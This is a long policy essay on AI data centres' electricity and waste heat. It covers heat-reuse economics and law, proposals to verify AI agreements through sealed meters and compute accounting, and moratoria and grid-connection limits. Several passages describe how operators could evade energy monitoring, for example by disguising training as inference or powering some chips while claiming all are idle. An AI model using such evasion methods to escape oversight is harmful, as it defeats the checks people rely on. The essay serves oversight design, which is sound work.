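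Reuse can also cut emissions. Codema reports that the Tallaght network saved 1,100 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> in its first year, or 0.29 tonnes per MWh of heat. This figure is plausible, since a gas boiler emits a little over 0.2 tonnes per MWh and an oil boiler about 0.3. In Odense, the heat helped Fjernvarme Fyn phase out coal.

The emissions savings claimed for Espoo are harder to accept. A Fortum manager quoted by Datacenter Forum expected the heat pump plants to save about 400,000 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>-equivalent a year while supplying 40% of the network's heat, or about 800,000 MWh. That is half a tonne per MWh, more than a coal boiler emits. The fuel that Fortum now plans to reduce is natural gas, which it burns when demand peaks. Replacing 800,000 MWh of heat from gas boilers would save less than half of the claimed amount, even if the electricity for the heat pumps caused no emissions.

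Some operators have reused most of their heat. *Faktenpapier Rechenzentren* (2023), by the German energy-efficiency business association DENEFF, reports an ERF of 0.67 for Cloud & Heat in 2016 and almost 0.70 for a British data centre. The British site has a capacity of 530 kilowatts, about what three to five current AI racks use. A site of that size can heat a few large buildings nearby, but a gigawatt campus would have to heat a large city to reuse the same share.

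Supporters argue that size can be an advantage because a larger data centre can justify the cost of longer pipes. Ramboll's *Meta*, a description of the Odense project, says that the bigger the data centre, the farther its heat can travel. Doubling a pipe's diameter roughly quadruples the water it carries at the same speed, while the cost of the trench and the steel rises much less. *Meta* also reports that 63% of Danish data centres plan to use their surplus heat. However, Denmark has unusually extensive heating networks, and the page describes Odense as relatively unique because Meta built its data centre inside a very large network.

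### Distance, summer and cost

Developers of AI data centres look first for electricity, and the places that have it often lack a heating network, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz points out about Germany in *Data centre update* (2026). The German industry association Bitkom says that operators are willing to supply their heat at no profit but cannot find suitable takers. Bitkom represents the operators, but the free heat in Tallaght and Odense supports its claim that price is not the obstacle.

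Long pipes could in principle connect remote campuses to cities. Carrying a gigawatt of heat with water that cools by 40 °C takes about 6 cubic metres of water a second, by the heat balance given earlier. At 3 metres a second, the water would need a pipe 1.6 metres wide and a second pipe of the same size to bring it back. The city would also have to connect enough buildings to use the heat, which takes far longer than building a data centre.

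A second difficulty is that servers give off heat all year, while in summer a heating network mostly needs it for hot water. Fortum therefore expects to use only 75% of the heat from Microsoft's two data centres, even though they are small compared with the network. IRENA suggests storing summer heat for the winter, but this takes very large tanks or pits. Fortum's new store holds 20,000 cubic metres of water and 800 MWh of heat. A gigawatt campus would fill it in 48 minutes, and storing the heat it gives off over three summer months would take about 2,700 such stores.

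Demand would limit reuse even without these losses. If a gigawatt campus stood next to the Espoo network and supplied all the network's heat, even on the coldest days, heat pumps with a COP of 4 would draw about 1.5 million MWh a year from the servers, or 17% of the energy the campus uses.

The cost per MWh depends mainly on how much heat customers buy. The Tallaght network cost €8 million to build, or about €30 per MWh if it delivers the 270,000 MWh that SEAI estimates. If deliveries had stayed at the first year's level, the figure would be €71. Fortum's plants cost about €225 million, or about €14 per MWh if they deliver 800,000 MWh a year for 20 years. These figures leave out interest, maintenance and the electricity for the heat pumps, and Fortum already had its network of pipes. They still support the view that large schemes can be cheaper, at least where the pipes already exist.

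Income from selling waste heat hardly matters to the operator of an AI data centre. A gigawatt campus that sold all its heat at €10 per MWh would earn €88 million a year. Its electricity would cost €526 million a year at €60 per MWh, and its chips cost far more. An operator that could open a site six months earlier by building far from any town would lose very little by wasting the heat.

Data centre operators usually put new chips into the same halls, where the grid connection is valuable, and newer chips tend to give warmer water. This reduces the risk, raised by sceptics, that a city could lose its heat source long before it has paid for the pipes. Technology companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, while SEAI expects the Tallaght heating plant to last 25 to 35. The heating company still needs a backup in case the operator leaves or cuts its load. Fortum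 has electric boilers and air heat pumps for this, and their cost is part of the €225 million.

### The legal duty to reuse heat

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres with a rated energy input above 1 megawatt to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. Anyone who plans or substantially refurbishes such a site must do a cost-benefit analysis. The directive sets no minimum share of heat that must be reused. For a remote AI campus, the analysis will usually show that the costs of reuse exceed the benefits, so the requirement no longer applies.

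The European Commission plans to go further by setting minimum targets for waste heat reuse and for energy and water efficiency, according to a draft report described in de Briant's *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission also published a revised draft of a rating scheme with an electronic label. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the label as mandatory, but *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an October 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes it as voluntary. According to the article, negotiations were still going on and minimum standards are expected in 2027.

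Industry groups oppose a prominent role for the ERF. The EUDCA, the European association of data centre operators, says its members do not regard it as a legitimate measure of operational efficiency and would accept it only as a bonus. Their objection is reasonable, since two identical data centres can have very different ERFs if only one is near a heating network. But this dependence on location also makes the ERF a useful measure of how well a developer chose the site, which determines most of the reuse.

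Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reuse at least 10% of their energy. The minimum rises to 15% for those that open from July 2027 and 20% for those that open from July 2028. A gigawatt campus would fall short of 20% even if it supplied all the heat for the Espoo network.

The German government now wants to loosen the duty. Its amendment, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), keeps the three percentages but gives new sites four years after opening to reach them. Heat that an operator uses in its own offices would count, although Gleiss Lutz expects this to make little difference because offices need so little. A site connected to a heating network could fall below the minimum. The duty would also not apply in any of these cases:

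- A later event for which the operator is not to blame reduces reuse below the minimum.
- A nearby municipality or network operator has agreed to develop a network that would allow the site to reach the minimum within ten years.
- A network operator does not accept an offer of heat at cost price within six months.
- A cost-benefit analysis shows that no reasonable connection to an existing or planned network is available.

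In the last three cases, the operator must leave room for the equipment to supply heat later. Gleiss Lutz expects the lack of a viable connection to be one of the most common situations, and explains that the government wants to give large AI data centres more freedom in choosing sites. The bill also excludes electricity for heat pumps from a site's PUE if the pumps only upgrade its waste heat, so operators would not be penalised for installing them.

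The maximum fine for breaking the reuse rule is €100,000. At €100 per MWh, a 100-megawatt data centre spends that much on electricity in about ten hours.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, argues that the amendment will raise Germany's energy use and make its savings target harder to meet. With the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and the Munich Environmental Institute, it estimated that the weaker rules would reduce the amount of heat reused in 2045 by about 10 terawatt-hours, according to the netzpolitik.org article. That equals an eighth of the electricity that a government-commissioned study projects German data centres will use by then. The estimate presumably depends on many new sites near heating networks, which the industry says are scarce.

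The German parliament first debated the bill on 24 September 2026 and referred it to committee (Bundestag, *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten*, 2026). In its article, netzpolitik.org expected the final vote in November. The stricter 2023 act applies until an amendment takes effect.

### What a regulator can learn from reused heat

A regulator can use metered heat deliveries and the ERF that operators report. A heat meter applies the heat balance formula to the water that passes through it. A heating company that takes the heat has its own reasons to measure it carefully, so the reading doesn't depend on what the operator reports. Subtracting the electricity that any heat pumps added from this reading gives the regulator a minimum for the data centre's energy use.

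That minimum is often far below the power a site actually draws. If Meta delivered 100,000 MWh of heat in a year, its Odense site must have drawn at least 11 megawatts on average, but it could have drawn ten times as much and released the rest of the heat into the air. Deliveries also vary with the weather. If they double in January, that is probably because people have turned up their radiators, and the computers may be doing the same work as in July.

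The ERF is the heat delivered for reuse divided by the site's total energy use. If a heating company has metered 100,000 MWh and the operator reports an ERF of 0.2, the site should have used 500,000 MWh. A regulator can compare this total with the electricity bill, and a mismatch would show that at least one figure is wrong. But the operator calculates the ERF from its own total, so the comparison provides no new evidence about that total unless someone else has measured it. The check also can't be used at sites that reuse no heat.

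Reporting is also patchy. The European Commission requires data centres to report waste heat reuse, among other indicators, to an EU database. By the Commission's first assessment in June 2025, about 770 sites had done so, roughly 36% of those required to, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Germany published its first national register in August 2026. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, it listed 319 sites by name and another 166 anonymously, out of an estimated 1,000 required to report, and their energy reuse factor (ERF) was just under 3%.

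Germany's existing requirement that companies report their waste heat is a more informative source. The bill would drop it for most companies, but operators of data centres above 1 megawatt would still have to report each site's address and annual waste heat, along with the heat's maximum thermal power, average temperature and variation over the year. They would report all the heat available, whether or not anyone uses it. Because nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat, an accurate report would show roughly how much power the site can draw and how much energy it uses. Most of this data would go on a public platform meant for heating companies, while data that could endanger public or national security would stay in a closed section.

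The platform would be a weak check on operators. They could leave a report unchanged for up to four years, while an AI data centre can replace its chips or double its capacity in much less time. Neither the bill's list of fines nor its spot checks cover missing or false heat reports. However, operators could be fined up to €50,000 for failing to send their data to the separate data centre register.

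## The case for watching AI through its electricity and heat

Regulators learn something about AI data centres from waste-heat laws, but only as a by-product. Some researchers want governments to measure electricity and heat specifically to check whether AI developers keep to agreed limits. They are mostly thinking of agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could. A national regulator could use the same methods more easily, because a company usually can't get its government or electricity supplier to help it hide.

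Large-scale AI needs a lot of power, which reaches the chips through cables and transformers. The verifier, the outside party that checks the operator, can measure that power there without opening a computer. It can also supply and seal the meter, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's reading.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, compares the resources that AI needs. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, so an inspector could easily miss them. Electricity needs power plants and substations, which are hard to miss, but it has many other uses. Specialised chips are bulky in large numbers and rarely used for anything but AI. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to account for chips, and they treat electricity as a way to observe what the chips do.

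In principle, the chips could report their own activity, but their security features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. The chips may also come from a designer or factory that the verifier doesn't trust. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million new H100s would cost $120 billion. A verifier can instead buy meters from a supplier it trusts and add them to existing chips.

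### Three tasks for the same data

The proposals would use energy data to help with three tasks: finding undeclared facilities, measuring how much computing a known facility does, and identifying what it runs. A monthly electricity bill may be enough to draw attention to a hidden site. To measure computing, a verifier needs to separate the power used by the chips from the power used by cooling and other equipment. To identify what the facility runs, the verifier needs power traces, which record how power use changes over time, probably with readings every second or more often.

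In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect the most from energy data. They count it among "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. A state could steal records from another country's grid operator or place its own devices to measure activity on the grid. If it knew how much energy reached a data centre, it could estimate the FLOP performed there. Wasil and colleagues accept that such rough estimates may reveal only large violations.

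In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power use would reveal hidden sites, since a state could spread a training run over many small ones. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards. At known sites, however, they think power meters could be useful. An inspector could read the code on some chips, confirm that they only run inference, and record their power draw as a baseline. After that, the inspector would only check that the power draw stayed close to the baseline. They think that without the initial code check, an operator might disguise training as inference, for instance by running it 20% slower.

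*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Data on electricity use would help the parties find chips kept elsewhere in violation of the treaty.

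| Proposal | Finding facilities | Measuring computing | Identifying the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Grid data and infrared images | Energy use converted to FLOP | Needs more precise monitoring |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip tracking first, power second | Power draw to confirm a shutdown | Power draw compared with an inspected baseline |
| Baker and colleagues | Satellite and infrared images as a supplement | Meters near the chips, compared with declared work | Power traces matched to declared work |
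| Scher and colleagues | Power lines, heat and unusual consumption, followed by inspection | Chip monitoring | Inspectors with access to the chips, later features built into them |

All four proposals combine energy data with other evidence, such as sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues propose the most precise use of meters, which is to show that a known site has no large amount of spare computing power for secret work.

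### From declaration to shutdown

A regime that combined these proposals would begin with the operator declaring to the verifier where its data centre is, which chips it holds, how much power it can draw, what backup generators it has and what work it does. The verifier would need this declaration to interpret later measurements, because a power reading of 100 megawatts means little unless the operator has stated what should be using it.

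The verifier would then compare the declaration with the electricity company's records, such as the size of the grid connection and the monthly consumption. The company needs accurate figures to bill its customers, so its records are a useful check on a private operator. A state that wanted to cheat could order its utilities to falsify their records, so a foreign verifier would also want its own evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that even publicly available satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centres. Inspectors would visit any site that used an unusual amount of power. They might, for example, visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre.

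At declared sites, the next step is to install sealed meters. A few standard meters could record the whole site's power. A site with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would need about 1,400 meters to measure each rack, or 100,000 to measure each chip. Meters closer to the chips give better estimates because the verifier has to subtract less power used by other equipment, but metering every chip may require redesigning the servers.

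Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that would reveal any tampering, with cameras to watch it. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They could check the power reading against the cooling system, since a site that removes 120 megawatts of heat cannot be using only 80 megawatts of electricity. This check matters most where the operator generates its own electricity, because a meter on the grid connection would not measure that supply.

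The verifier would then ask whether the declared work explains the readings. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, the meters show only which chips were active and for how long, and the verifier calculates how much of that time the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days (7.2 million chip-hours), and the operator declares one training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. At the same rate, the chips could have performed about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the remaining 1.6 million chip-hours, three times the draft treaty's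 limit.

However, an honest operator whose program reached only 39% utilisation would have needed all 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier could reduce such false alarms by assuming a lower utilisation, but an operator with a more efficient program could then hide more work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help operators make their programs more efficient, so that honest operators can account for their chip-hours.

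Another version starts from the power itself:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here N is the number of operations, P(t) is the chips' power at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule. The difficulty is that e(t) changes with the type of work, the temperature and the chips' clock speed. In a third version, the verifier checks whether the detailed power trace fits the declared work.

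In every version, the verifier also has to confirm that the declared work took place, because an operator could invent a training run to explain the electricity use. The meter shows how much chip time the operator has to explain. To check the explanation, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier repeat random parts of the run on separate computers and compare the results.

If the figures don't match, the verifier would first ask for an explanation. The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the other party can request an inspection at short notice. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might also repeat more of the declared work, interview more staff or, in a serious case, read the operator's code.

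In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could already confirm a shutdown from the site's power draw, if it also knew about any on-site generation. Thermal images might help too. Electricity use is clearest as evidence in this case, because a chip without power can't run any program.

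But the operator would have to disconnect the chips, not just leave them idle, because 100,000 idle H100s still draw about 7 megawatts. An operator that claimed they were all idle could switch off 90,000 and run the other 10,000 at nearly full power, and the total power draw would be almost the same.

As a last resort, the draft treaty allows states to sabotage or bomb another state's data centres if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Misreading a meter could therefore do enormous harm. Scher and colleagues require such actions to be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies they want states to try sanctions and other pressure first. Because estimates can shift so much with the assumed utilisation, a discrepancy in energy data could justify an inspection but not an attack.

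### Grids, bills and the environment

Most people who want data centres to disclose their energy use want this for reasons other than dangerous AI. Grid planners need to know where to build power lines, households worry about their bills, and environmental regulators want to reduce emissions and waste.

Even the US government has to estimate how much electricity the country's data centres use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bases its model on equipment shipments, as the IEA does. It forecasts 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. Measurements from individual sites would show whether such models start from an accurate estimate of current use.

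*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), bases its case for disclosure on the needs of the grid. It says that Congress strengthened the government's powers to collect energy information in the 1970s, when the country faced supply shortages, and that the problem now is rapidly growing demand and an unstable grid.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked for mandatory reporting in March 2026. In a letter published by Warren's office, they argued that the government needs the data to plan the grid and to check whether seven technology companies are keeping their pledge to provide or pay for the new power supply their data centres need.

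This support helps those who want to oversee AI, because a government can start collecting the data before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is. But someone checking a limit on AI needs figures for each site soon enough to act on them, whereas a grid planner can do a lot with regional totals and forecasts of peak demand.

### What the law already collects

The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report once a year. Under a 2024 European Commission regulation, operators report each site's location, installed IT power, total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment. They also report water use, reused waste heat and the capacity of their servers and storage. Because operators report both energy figures, a regulator can subtract the energy used for cooling and other overhead without guessing the PUE.

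The EU's data has large gaps. Operators measure and report the figures themselves, and most sites had not reported by the Commission's first assessment. The reporting duty doesn't apply to data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, which are among the sites a rival state would most want to check. The public sees mainly national totals because the rules protect trade secrets.

The United States has no comparable national requirement yet. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each. The EIA told Senator Warren in an April letter that answers had to be voluntary under the type of approval it had used for the pilots.

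The agency also told the senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Warren's office. It formally proposed the survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents. The proposal is open for public comment until 26 January 2027.

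Electricity companies already hold more detailed records. They commonly meter large customers every 15 minutes or every hour, and a government could require them to hand over these readings without installing anything. The available and proposed sources compare as follows:

| Source | Sites covered | Frequency | Value for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | IT power of 500 kW or more, except defence sites | Yearly | A list of declared sites and their size |
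| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW or more | Yearly | The same for the United States |
| Electricity company meters | All grid customers | Often every 15 to 60 minutes | Unexplained loads and sudden growth |
| Sealed meters near the chips | Sites under an agreement | Seconds or less | Active chip time, possibly the type of work |

The yearly reports could help inspectors find undeclared sites. If a grid operator sees a new 80-megawatt load where the register lists no data centre, an inspector has a reason to visit. Even an incomplete register narrows the search, because inspectors can rule out the sites it lists.

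A yearly total is too coarse to measure a particular training run. A gigawatt campus at 70% load uses about 6.1 TWh a year, and a run as large as Grok 4's would be 5% of that. Changes in customer demand could easily hide it. The report might also arrive a year after the run had finished.

The reporting thresholds also leave out sites that matter under the draft treaty. At the 1,260 watts per chip estimated for Grok 4's training, a site at the proposed EIA threshold of 1 megawatt could power about 800 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over five weeks. A cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the EIA threshold. Existing laws therefore suit an agreement about the largest data centres much better than they suit the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

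Data collected for statistics may also be unavailable for enforcement. US law restricts how agencies can use data they collected under a promise of statistical confidentiality. If the EIA makes that promise to data centres, an AI regulator might see only totals and would then need its own power to demand each site's figures.

### Reactors, cannabis and cryptocurrency miners

The closest precedent for a sealed meter comes from the nuclear safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Research reactors can make plutonium. A common rule of thumb is that they make about one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A 25-megawatt reactor running for most of a year can therefore make about 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. At some larger research reactors, the agency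 installs monitors that measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water. It uses these measurements to calculate the reactor's power, with the same heat balance that applies to a data centre, and compares the result with the operator's declaration.

This shows that states will sometimes accept a foreign agency's instruments in a sensitive plant. But heat is a better measure of fission than of computation, because each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, while the number of operations a chip performs per joule varies with its workload. The monitors also cover reactors the IAEA already knows about. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

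Police have also used electricity and heat to look for hidden activity, mostly indoor cannabis growing, which requires lamps that use a lot of power. In 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal camera at the Oregon home of Danny Kyllo, whom they suspected of growing cannabis. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually hot. A judge granted a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

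In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agents' thermal scan of a house was a search that required a warrant. The majority relied on the special protection of the home, which a data centre doesn't have. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the court had allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. *Kyllo* is therefore probably a weak obstacle to thermal imaging of industrial buildings, though it would matter if a treaty covered small clusters in people's homes.

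A Canadian case comes closer to a power trace. At the request of the Calgary police, an electricity company attached a recording meter to the line supplying a suspect's house. Over five days, the meter recorded a cycle of power use typical of lamps in a cannabis farm. In *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted this evidence although the police had no warrant for the meter. The method worked because growers ran their lamps on a regular timer and had little reason to expect such a recording. An AI developer under a treaty would know about the meter and could change how its chips run.

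Heat and electricity are also poor evidence of what a building is for. In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity. The clues had led police to a hidden computing site, but they learned what it was only by going inside. Utility records can also miss stolen electricity, because power that bypasses the meter never appears on a bill.

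In early 2024, the EIA used emergency authority to begin a mandatory survey of one type of computing site, cryptocurrency mines. It halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The agency also agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

The miners' lawsuit stopped an emergency survey but did not settle whether the EIA could collect the same data through the ordinary procedure. The agency has moved more cautiously with data centres, running voluntary pilots and then opening a 60-day comment period. That makes the new survey easier to defend in court, but nearly three years passed between the halted survey and the new proposal. A government that wanted energy data quickly in an AI emergency would do better to have the legal authority beforehand.

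### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed power data can reveal how busy a company's chips are and when a long training run starts or stops, which might help a competitor predict the company's next model. Scher and colleagues reply that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other kinds of intelligence, so states can share it more readily. That is convincing for a site's monthly total but less so for second-by-second traces, because a trace detailed enough to identify the work also reveals some of the company's business.

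A verifier's device inside a data centre could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, published design and use it everywhere. The operator could scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read their records on site under the operator's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. These precautions are easier to apply to a meter than to a modern processor, because a meter has far fewer parts that could hide something.

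Checking the declared work is a bigger threat to trade secrets, because the verifier needs the operator's code, training data and model to repeat parts of a run. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would control everything that left the room. In the strictest version, the verifier would learn only whether the operator had complied. Nobody has yet built a cluster that rival states would trust, and the methods for detecting a faked training run need more work. Until then, a state would have to choose between weaker checks and giving inspectors more access.

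Some data centres hold military or intelligence systems, and a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors near them. Scher and Thiergart cite this as a reason not to search every site that draws a lot of power. Most of those data centres wouldn't contain AI chips, so inspectors would intrude on many secret but irrelevant facilities. Tracking AI chips from the factory would let inspectors concentrate on the sites that have them.

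How serious these objections are depends on how small a site the rules cover. Baker and colleagues would check only work using thousands of AI chips for several months, which very few organisations can afford. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would also cover university laboratories and small companies.

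## The case for holding AI back by limiting its power

Some people want governments to restrict the electricity that AI data centres use, as well as measure it. Restrictions could slow the growth of AI or let officials stop a dangerous system in an emergency.

The argument for limiting AI through its electricity use starts with how slowly the supply grows. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it in minutes, but supplying a gigawatt of electricity takes power plants, substations and often new transmission lines, all of which take years to build. If a government refuses a developer a grid connection, the developer can't quickly replace it unless it can generate its own power.

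Governments already control many of the approvals a large site needs, such as environmental permits and grid connections, so they can act quickly. On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas asked for a pause on new connections, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, complied the same day, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Electricity enters a site at a few known points. Cutting the power there and shutting off the batteries and backup generators stops every chip at the site, whatever software it runs.

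Governments could use four instruments: moratoria on new sites, conditions on grid connections, caps on load, and emergency disconnection.

### Moratoria on new sites

A moratorium withholds an approval that new sites need, usually for a set time or until officials finish a study. Existing sites normally keep running, so a moratorium slows the growth of computing without reducing the amount already in use.

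The most far-reaching proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that brings liquid coolant to individual components.

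The bill would stop construction and upgrading of these sites on the day it became law, even at half-built campuses. The ban on upgrading could matter a great deal, because operators can otherwise add computing capacity without any new power by installing newer, more efficient chips. But the bill doesn't say whether replacing chips counts as upgrading.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met many conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that the federal government must approve AI products before their release. Others concern job losses, sharing the industry's wealth, household electricity bills, the climate, subsidies, union labour and a local veto over new sites. To discourage developers from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which is probably every other country at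 present.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Associated Press had judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). The November elections helped the bill's supporters. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium (*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*). That is less than a tenth of Congress, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

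New York became the first state with a statewide pause on data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid.

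The pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's environmental effects, though people often call it a one-year pause. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley, another law firm, points out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) that the order sets no deadline.

The order also leaves several ways to keep building. It doesn't affect local permits, state permits that involve no discretion, or applications that the state had already judged complete. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can redesign a project to stay below 50 megawatts.

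New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, which had still not reached her on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Texas introduced two pauses on data centres in 2026. In August, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit data centres that wanted to join the grid, and ERCOT stopped approving start-up for those of 75 megawatts or more. In September, he halted their environmental permits. The state began issuing permits again in November, but National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT must report on the audit by 10 December.

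The Texas queue shows why regulators wanted better information. Developers had requested 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Sites could continue if they already had approval, had their own power plants, or were in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

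Other states may follow. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April, but legislators in at least a dozen more states had proposed moratoria by June (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised an immediate statewide moratorium in Texas.

Local governments have gone further than most states. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had paused data centre construction, according to Ruddock's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (2025). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November 2026 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other counts go as high as 47.

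The measures vary a lot. Granville, Ohio, banned all data centre construction. A Kansas measure bans sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A site with dry coolers might avoid the Kansas ban however much electricity it used.

A moratorium also favours companies that already have sites. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to face less competition and might charge higher rents. The AI developers with the most computing capacity would keep it, and new rivals would struggle to catch up.

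### Conditions on a grid connection

Before a large customer can draw power, the grid operator studies whether the lines and power plants can support the extra load. The customer then signs a contract. Regulators can attach conditions to that contract and refuse to connect anyone who doesn't accept them. In principle, a condition could require a sealed meter or forbid training runs above a certain size.

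Texas has the most detailed law of this kind, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), passed in 2025. Its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, and regulators may lower that threshold. The customer must:

- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study
- show that it controls the land
- provide financial security for the new grid equipment
- reveal whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one
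- declare its backup generators

These conditions mainly discourage speculative requests and protect other customers from paying for unused power lines, and none concerns what the computers do. The law requires regulators to support business development while keeping the grid reliable, so a serious developer should be able to meet the conditions. In November 2026, regulatory staff proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them. The contract would also require data on their energy and water use and would allow audits.

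Federal rules are meant to connect data centres faster. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) quotes the department's aim of doing this "in a timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner". On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their connection rules, and described the purpose as "speeding integration of large energy users".

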